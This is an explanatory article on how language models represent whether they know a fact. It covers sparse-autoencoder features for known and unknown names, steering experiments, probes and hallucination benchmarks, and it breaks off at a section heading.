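# Finding where a language model's knowledge of itself ends, and using that boundary to prevent hallucinations and decline questions

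## What it means for a model to know its own limits

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. In the process it stores facts, but its knowledge has limits. Beyond those limits, the model can still write fluently, but what it writes is often false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for fluent output that is false or invented.

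*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem by asking a model when the famous basketball player LeBron James was born, and then when Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, was born. A competent model answers the first question correctly. It may decline the second, usually by saying it lacks the information, or it may supply a date just as fluently. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, declined the question about Brown, but across a larger test set of players, films, songs and cities it did not know, it declined only some of the time.

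Models carry internal signals of whether they can answer a question. A developer who can read such a signal can have the system decline, fetch a document, or hand the question to a larger model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as reasons to want one. A more speculative use is to make a model treat a chosen subject, perhaps a dangerous one, as though it were outside the model's knowledge. All these uses depend on how accurate the signal is and on whether the model's behaviour follows it.

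### Two boundaries

A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it reliably answers correctly from those it does not. Studies define "reliably" in different ways. Chen and colleagues place a question inside the boundary if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, which means picking the most probable next word at every step. They treat this test as a heuristic, since another way of generating text might have produced a better answer. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), defines two boundaries. A fact lies within the "outward" boundary if the model gets it right under every wording the tester tries, and within the wider "parametric" boundary if the model gets it right under at least one wording.

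Ferrando and colleagues sorted names instead of questions. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between. This gives an experiment two clearly different groups to compare, but many real questions must fall in between.

The second boundary is the limit of a model's *self-knowledge*, the information inside it about what it can and cannot do. A model may hold a fact without any internal sign that it does, or show every sign of holding a fact it lacks. Together, the two boundaries divide facts into four categories, a version of the scheme of known and unknown unknowns that *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) and other papers apply to language models.

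| | The model's internal signal is right | The signal is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | LeBron James's date of birth. The name registers as familiar and the model gives the correct date. | The model gives James's date of birth under one wording. Under another, the question registers as beyond it and it declines. |
| **The model does not know the answer** | Wilson Brown's date of birth. The name registers as unfamiliar. The model may decline, or may invent a date anyway. | Barack Obama's birthplace, if the model answers "Chicago". The name is familiar, the link to Chicago is strong, and the answer is wrong. |

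*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of hallucination. Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, so a model can draw on that strong association and wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Asked about Brenda Johnston, of whom it has no knowledge, the model might make up "Portland". A reader who sees only the text can't tell the two kinds apart, but they differ a good deal inside the model, because only the Obama answer draws on a real association with the name.

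The lower left cell is the promising one for preventing hallucinations, because the model already contains information that something is wrong. The task is to make the model, or the software around it, act on that information. The lower right cell holds *confident errors*, wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with the internal signs of knowing. Reading the internal signal more carefully does not help with these errors, because the signal itself is wrong. The 2024 survey left this cell undefined because researchers had barely studied it.

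The upper right cell is also a problem, though a less alarming one, because a system that declines questions it could have answered is safe but not very useful.

### Other reasons to decline

A missing fact is one reason for a model not to answer, and the literature does not always keep it apart from the others.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) used "self-knowledge" to mean the ability to recognise unanswerable or unknowable questions. They tested 20 models and found some of this ability, but much less than in people. The skill is useful, but it doesn't necessarily require a model to know anything about itself. A model could learn from wording alone that a question about what the universe was like before it existed is unanswerable, without any information about which facts it has stored. The questions about James and Brown differ only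 in the name, so only something about the model's own knowledge can separate them.

When a user instead supplies a document and asks about it, the model has to compare the question with the document. If a lease does not mention pets, the model should say so when asked about them, however much it has learned about leases in general.

A model that refuses a harmful request, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent, may still know the answer. Ferrando and colleagues use "knowledge refusal" for declining on grounds such as a lack of information, and distinguish it from refusal on safety grounds. The more common term for knowledge refusal is *abstention*. Abstention and safety refusal can look alike in a model's output, which becomes a problem when someone tries to make a model abstain on a dangerous subject.

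### What happens inside the model

A model begins by cutting text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four of them in the example that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to every list. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$ the rule is

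$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list after that layer, also called the *activation* or hidden state. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the component that copies information from one token's position to another. It only looks backwards, so a token can receive information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

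After the final layer, the model converts the activation at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in the models that Geva and colleagues examined. These probabilities always add up to one, so some token is always the most likely continuation, whether the prompt is about Wilson Brown or LeBron James. The model says "I don't know" only if its training has made those words likely.

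An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers look in that space for meaningful *directions*. A direction is a fixed vector $d$. The product $d \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it, and for a well-chosen $d$ that one number can indicate a property such as "this name is unfamiliar". A *probe* is a small classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples. The researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activations, notes which questions the model got right, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

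$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as a probability of success. A probe that works shows that the activation contains the information. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a separate matter, and to test it the researcher has to change the activation and watch what the model then does.

The best guide to where to look in the model is research on how models recall facts correctly. Geva and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe a three-step process.

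1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of the name, the activation fills up with things related to it. Geva and colleagues converted these activations back into words and looked at the top 50. In the later layers close to half of the words had to do with the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "retired". Most of this material came from the early MLPs.
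2. Attention carries information forward to the end of the prompt, where the model will make its prediction. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives first and information about the subject follows.
3. Late layers extract the attribute that the question calls for, here "Apple", from everything the model has gathered about the subject. Attention usually does this too, so steps two and three partly run together. Geva and colleagues saw this form of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

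Experiments that blocked attention between positions support the second step. When the last position could not attend to the name across a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%.

The outline has held up in newer models, though the details vary. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, where early attention gathers the name into its last token and later attention extracts the facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in the Qwen family, early attention contributes more at that token than the MLPs do. The best position for a probe may therefore differ between model families.

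The last token of the name is therefore a natural place to look for self-knowledge. It is the first position at which the model has seen the whole name, and the model has not yet begun its answer. The enrichment step can add plenty of information there for LeBron James, but for Wilson Brown it has only a common first name and surname to work with.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the evidence in this field consists of a detector's scores. For example, a detector might rate nine questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong. If the model gets four wrong and five right, the detector might have given the wrong ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the right ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

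If the system flags everything above 0.55, it catches three of the four errors. That is a *recall* of 75%. It also flags one of the five good answers, a *false positive rate* of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four errors and raises the false positive rate to 60%.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores above a randomly chosen good answer. Four errors and five good answers make 20 pairs, and the error has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC here is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cheang and colleagues report 0.86 to 0.93 for detectors on LLaMA-3 when the hallucination has no real link to the name, as with Brenda Johnston. When it rests on a strong association, as with Obama and Chicago, the range falls to between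 0.48, which is no better than guessing, and 0.69.

A system with a respectable AUROC can still work poorly in a product when errors are rare. If the model gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, a system with the same 75% recall and 20% false positive rate flags 30 errors and 192 correct answers.

Measuring the model's own behavior, rather than what a detector can read from it, also requires two numbers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) averages the share of known questions that the model answers correctly and the share of unknown questions to which it responds that it doesn't know. A model that answers everything scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a model that declines everything scores the reverse, so both average 0.5. Giving them the same score seems right, since neither separates known questions from unknown ones.

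### How often current models guess

The best models of late 2026 still differ enormously in what they do at the edge of their knowledge. The figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the design. The model gets hard questions with short, definite answers, no documents and no search tools, along with an instruction to answer only if confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

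$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partly correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes questions the model got right. It measures how often a model guesses wrong when it cannot give the correct answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 59% | November 2026 |
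| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | October 2026 |

The first row is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies, and each company has its own scale. Argon's top setting was "high", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). All four figures are from version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions across 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing them directly with scores from the original version.

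A model with a low hallucination rate can know less than one with a higher rate. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 questions per 100. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48. If that score is still correct answers minus incorrect ones per 100 questions, as in the original paper, then a 50% hallucination rate implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus 5.5 would then know more than Carbon but give false answers more than three times as often. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern among less accurate models in the original test. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly with a rate of 26%.

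These figures measure behaviour and do not show what causes it. GPT-6.2 Astra might have no usable internal signal of whether it knows the answer to the questions it guesses at, which would make its wrong answers confident errors. Or it might have a good signal that training has taught it to override, perhaps because so much scoring rewards a guess over a blank. Argon's 4% could likewise reflect better self-knowledge, or only a greater readiness to decline, including on questions it would have got right. Separating these explanations requires access to the models' activations, which outside researchers generally have only for models with public weights, such as Gemma and LLaMA.

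## Finding the features that mark a name as known or unknown

Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) searched Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for a direction at the last token of a name that separates names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They wanted a direction that works for any kind of name.

### Sorting the names

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. Wikidata also lists attributes for each name, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. Ferrando and colleagues turned each attribute into a sentence for the model to finish, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They graded the completions with a string comparison that tolerates small differences in spelling.

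Ferrando and colleagues count a name as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it gets none right. This rule produces errors in both directions. A model might correctly guess two attributes of a film it has no information about, or it might have learned many facts about a player and still miss the three that the test covers. The researchers accept these errors because they did not need a perfect sort.

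They used 50% of the names to find features, 10% to tune settings and 40% for tests. They ran the model on every name and saved the activation at the name's last token at each layer.

### Splitting activations into features

A single number in an activation rarely stands for anything a person could name. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

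$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that direction in the activation $x$. Nearly all of these strengths are zero. A direction together with its strength is a *feature*, which is active when its strength is above zero. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder that describes each activation of Qwen3-1.7B with 50 of 32,768 possible features.

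Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The right-hand term counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The autoencoder therefore has to describe activations accurately with few features, and these features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

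Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and LlamaScope for Llama 3.1, two existing sets of autoencoders with one for every layer of the model. Gemma Scope was trained on ordinary text and the base version of Gemma 2, before any tuning for chat, with no labels marking names as known or unknown. A probe, by contrast, is trained on such labels and learns whatever distinction they define. If a feature in Gemma Scope separates known names from unknown ones, the autoencoder learned it as a useful way of describing text.

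### The separation score

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on known names and how often on unknown names. The *separation score* is the difference between the two fractions:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. A feature active on 90% of known names and 88% of unknown names scores 0.02, and it probably responds to names in general. Reversing the subtraction finds features that mark unknown names. The score depends only on whether a feature is active, not on how strongly.

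A good score on one kind of name can mislead. A feature that separates famous basketball players from obscure ones might only be a feature for basketball, which would be no help with songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore worked out a score for each of the four types and ranked every feature by its worst one. Two imaginary features show how this works:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Worst score |
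|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Feature B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Feature A has the higher average, but the rule selects B because it works at least moderately well for every type of name. The rule selects the feature with the largest $\min_t s_{j,t}$ across all layers, where $t$ is the type of name. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens in ordinary text, to limit the search to features specific to names.

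In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak at about layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The highest-scoring feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Its counterpart for unknown names is active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan", which adds only one letter to the famous athlete's name.

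These features are useful but far from perfect detectors. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested both on 800 names that were not used to select the features. The known-name feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name feature 0.745.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, too late for the models' training data. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6%, 22% and 13% for the known-name feature. The unknown-name feature was active more often in all three models, as it should be for unfamiliar songs, but it was inactive on almost half of the songs in each Gemma model. They note that some of the titles may well have appeared in the training text anyway.

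Ferrando and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the features' activity and token probability in ordinary text. This suggests that the features don't just track how predictable each token is, which was a possible explanation because famous names are easy to predict from their first few tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, each feature was active on only about one token in 200, although the tokens that activated the unknown-name feature tended to be less predictable than average.

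### Steering a model with them

So far this shows only that the features go along with known and unknown names. To see whether they can change what a model does, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* the chat version of Gemma 2 by adding a feature's direction to its activations:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They applied this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550. This makes the added vector about twice as long as the activation.

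The test counted refusals over sets of 100 questions about unknown names. Gemma 2 2B declined some of these questions without steering. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of them, across players, films, cities and songs, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about the fictional Wilson Brown, but lowered the refusal rate only slightly over the whole test.

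One example shows how the reply changes with steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin without steering. At a strength of 100 it answered only "Germany", and at 200 it said it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used in the experiments, it started to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. At 1,200 it began with a fragment of a word and then refused.

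Ferrando and colleagues then did the reverse and removed the unknown-name direction altogether. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the activations, subtracting from each row its component along $d$:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is a row vector of length one. After this edit no part of the model can write anything along that direction, and Gemma 2 2B declined far less often. The same two experiments in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results. In Llama the known-name direction did not reduce refusals at all.

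The features work in the chat model even though their directions came from the base model. Google tuned Gemma 2 to decline some questions, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this tuning reused a distinction the model had already learned from text.

### What the features do to recall

The unknown-name feature also affects whether the model looks up facts. Late in recall, attention components called *heads* copy attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found two such heads in Gemma 2 2B that matter for all four types of name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they copy attributes such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to a known name than to an unknown one.

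Adding the unknown-name direction made the heads attend less to the name, even if it was a famous one, and adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect. These tests used much lower steering strengths than the refusal tests, 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's effect on attention with the effects of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-name feature raised attention significantly more than seven, and the unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature again raised attention significantly more than all ten, but the unknown-name feature with the highest separation score lowered it significantly more than only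 one. The feature with the second-highest score lowered it significantly more than nine, so the feature with the highest separation score was not the one with the most influence on attention.

If these results hold in general, a model that treats a name as unfamiliar is more likely to decline and also retrieves less about the name. Steering a model to decline could then work partly by keeping it from retrieving facts it has stored.

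### A feature for uncertain answers

A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact a user wants. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal that tracks knowledge of that fact more closely, using the older chat model Gemma 2B. They dropped the questions it declined and compared its right answers with its wrong ones, this time reading activations at a token after the whole question and just before the reply. They ranked features by a t-statistic, the difference between a feature's average strength on right and wrong answers relative to its spread. As before, a feature ranked high only if it did well even on the type of name where it did worst.

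The top-scoring feature was more active before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active in sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or a game listing with its platforms "TBA". The model apparently represents its own lack of an answer in much the same way as a fact that is not yet publicly known. The score is modest, though, and it excludes questions about players because Gemma 2B declined nearly all of them.

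### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the same behaviour in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model that replaces its MLPs with 30 million features. For a single prompt, they could then draw an *attribution graph*, a map of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the substitute produced its reply. Because such a graph describes the substitute, they tested the main findings by changing features in Claude itself.

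Researchers invented a person named Michael Batkin. When they gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a program that predicts text, because the name of a sport is very likely to come next. When they asked Claude, as a chat assistant, which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

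The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant switch them on, so Claude starts out inclined to decline any question. A group of "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthens this inclination. Other features push Claude to name a sport, but for Batkin they are too weak to overcome that inclination.

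When the name is Michael Jordan, the famous basketball player, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group of features, so Claude replies "Basketball" instead of refusing.

This arrangement may explain how a feature can pick out names that a model has never seen. Invented names have little in common, but a feature that is on for every name until something familiar turns it off would not need to detect anything they share.

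Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin question. Claude stopped apologising and named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

### The Karpathy citation

The names of two real researchers are more revealing. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, Claude responded that it could not do so with confidence. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

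| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Too weak to matter | Active | Declines |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Active | Inhibited | "Basketball" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Inhibited | Names a paper by other people |

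Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and Claude declined. Claude had probably recognised the name, which switched off the refusal, and then had to produce a title, so it guessed a well-known paper on deep learning.

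The known-answer features seem to respond to the name rather than to whether Claude has stored a paper that Karpathy wrote. Familiarity is a reasonable guide to knowledge, because a model has usually learned more facts about names that occur often in its training data. But it fails in cases like this one, where the model recognizes the name, doesn't know the answer, and gives a wrong one.

Ferrando and colleagues also caution that awareness of names does not imply other kinds of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts. They state in the ICLR proceedings version of their abstract that the features show that models can have self-knowledge, but in the other version they say only that the features suggest that models might.

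The Anthropic study also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter. Some of their interventions failed; for example, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The successful interventions needed strengths well above those in the original prompts, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

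The labels on such features are also imprecise. An August 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an "I don't know" feature that activates more strongly when Claude plays a child. Claude knows the answer to the question in that test, so in this case the feature corresponds to pretending not to know.

### The features at their ordinary strength

Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. both had to steer features strongly. Strong steering may trigger behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use, so these results leave unclear whether a model relies on the features without intervention. Che and Li examined this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the two features that Ferrando et al. had chosen.

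They first repeated the published steering. On 400 questions about unknown names, it raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%. They then took 400 new questions and changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. Setting the feature near the 95th percentile of its values in normal use raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the level the published steering reaches, which is higher than any they had observed in normal use, raised the share by 12 points. Much of the 46-point effect therefore seems to depend on adding the direction at the later tokens too.

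Che and Li next matched 148 questions about unknown names with 148 of the same kind about known names. Gemma declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Che and Li copied a feature's value from the question about an unknown name into its known-name partner and measured how much of that gap appeared. They also copied in the opposite direction and measured how much of the gap disappeared.

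To check whether the autoencoder was at fault, they repeated the test with a simpler direction, the difference between the average activation on known names and the average on unknown names. They tested both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, and for Llama they had 400 pairs and a gap of 44.8 points.

| What they copied | Share of the gap that appears in known questions | Share of the gap that disappears from unknown questions |
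|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four results for the single features differs reliably from zero. The test is small, and a share of 0.12 is a net change in about five questions. Still, an effect near the size expected from the steering results would have shown up.

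The differences of averages do much better, so the activations at that token hold information that matters for declining. In Llama, the direction is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it changes little. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate, as Che and Li acknowledge. The same could be true of the single features. Their low scores do not contradict the large effect of removing a direction from all of the weights, because that removal acts on every layer and token at once.

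Another test used names with a rare alias, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, which is also called BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the familiar name. The known-name feature is also stronger for the familiar name, so it might cause the gain. Copying the entire activation from the familiar name into the question with the alias recovered 10.6 points of the gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

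The evidence suggests that these features do detect whether a name is known and that a developer can use them to force a refusal, but that each plays at most a small part in whether Gemma answers or refuses. Detecting an unknown name and changing the model's response to it are therefore best treated as separate problems. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. A direction that perfectly separated fake names from real ones had little effect on behaviour, and pushing along it led to more fabrication. A different direction produced refusals but was a weak detector. Tilting the detecting direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on one part of a held-out test, so the two can be partly combined.

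### Whether declining is really the default

The default of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is to decline. Other models seem to have different defaults. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, and it got 235 right, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All the questions it declined were about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all questions about such events mention a year. When asked about obscure facts from before the cutoff, the model answered and was usually wrong.

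Kazei then searched an autoencoder's dictionary for features that distinguish the declined questions from the wrong answers. One feature was active on all the declined questions and is tied to the word "as", the usual opening of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The wrong answers had no comparable feature. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and needs a trigger to decline, the reverse of the pattern in Claude.

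Pushing the "as" feature made the model start with a refusal phrase on all 30 questions tested. Only about a third of the replies turned out to be refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave about the same result. So this feature controls how a reply begins and has little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

Kazei suspects that the default depends on how a model is trained after it has learned to predict text. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, and Meta's training for the Llama 3 family includes a stage that generates refusals for questions the model tends to get confidently wrong. Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude and Llama, but it fits there loosely at best, because the 2B version declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown names.

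Evidence from base models supports the idea that refusal by default comes from later training. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the base version of the model does not refuse by default. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", its top prediction was golf, at 12%. Boosting the features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin to twice their normal strength made basketball the top prediction, while boosting them to five times made the output nonsensical.

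In the same post, removing all 4,697 of those Jordan features cut the probability of "basketball" for Jordan himself from 73% to 42%, but removing the same number of random features did about as much damage. Experiments that delete features need a comparison with random features, because without one, general disruption can be mistaken for evidence of a circuit.

### Larger models and other languages

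Most of this work uses models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched for these features in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for reasoning. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81 and came from the middle layers, as in Gemma. A simple probe scored 0.89, though with a sample of this size the difference could be chance. Detection therefore also works in a model ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. Control again worked less well than detection, since steering with a single feature did not make the model any better at matching its confidence to what it knew.

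*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) compared facts that models recall with facts they get wrong, using Gemma 2 and Pythia, a family of research models. Activations separate the two only in models above a minimum size, but in those models the separation appears very early in training.

Evidence from languages other than English is thinner. The forum post reports tests on three pairs of names in Arabic, also in base Gemma 2 2B. Boosting Jordan's features worked at normal strength but failed at double strength, which still worked in English. When asked in Arabic for the Eiffel Tower's city, the model's top guess was Dubai. Boosting the tower's features on a made-up tower also raised the probability of Dubai, so the features carried over what the model associated with the name, even when the association was false.

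*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single units, which it calls entity cells, that each respond to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same cell ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts, so a model can use shared components to recognise a name across writing systems. The results for the newer Qwen3-8B were less clear.

Detectors can still work better in some languages than in others. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reads hidden states to catch false answers, not unfamiliar names. On one benchmark with the model Mistral-7B, it scored 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French, 89.1% in Bangla and 78.5% in Amharic. Scores were higher for languages that are better represented in the underlying models.

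The most systematic study outside English, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), is on Polish. It tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

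Brzezinka used no autoencoder and mainly measured how far activity inside the MLPs is concentrated in a few units or spread over many. This measure requires no training and only one pass through the model. It separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or more in every group and at every model size. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the models were not simply reacting to strings that look made up. Name length in tokens, a cruder clue, reached an AUROC of only 0.68 at best for athletes.

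Even the smallest Bielik model, then, distinguished famous names from the others almost perfectly, which left little room to improve with size. The accuracy of the models' answers about famous athletes did improve with size. Brzezinka asked each model five times who each of the 42 famous athletes was, and counted an athlete as correct only if all five answers passed a strict check. The 1.5B model got none right, and the larger models got 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient check, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33.

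The models also almost never used the distinction when they replied. Brzezinka collected 2,520 responses about athletes, and the models declined to answer in only two of them, even though two-thirds were about people who were obscure or did not exist.

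## Training a probe to predict success before the model answers

Features that respond to names can mislead, as with the paper that Claude wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy. A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict whether the model will answer a given question correctly. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question and before it writes anything.

### Where the idea came from

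Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an output to each model and retrained the whole model along with it. On new trivia questions, P(IK) from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. This result may partly reflect self-knowledge that the retraining created.

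Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a small probe called KEEN without changing the model itself. They gave the model only the words "This document describes" followed by a name such as Napoleon, and KEEN predicted the share of questions about him that the model would answer correctly. Across six models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the true shares, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for views of each name's Wikipedia page, a measure of fame. KEEN's predictions therefore reflect more than fame, but it gives one score per name, so it can't distinguish an easy question about Napoleon from a hard one.

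Most later probes predict success on a whole question, as P(IK) does, and leave the model unchanged, as KEEN does. The method has seven steps.

### Step 1: Collect questions

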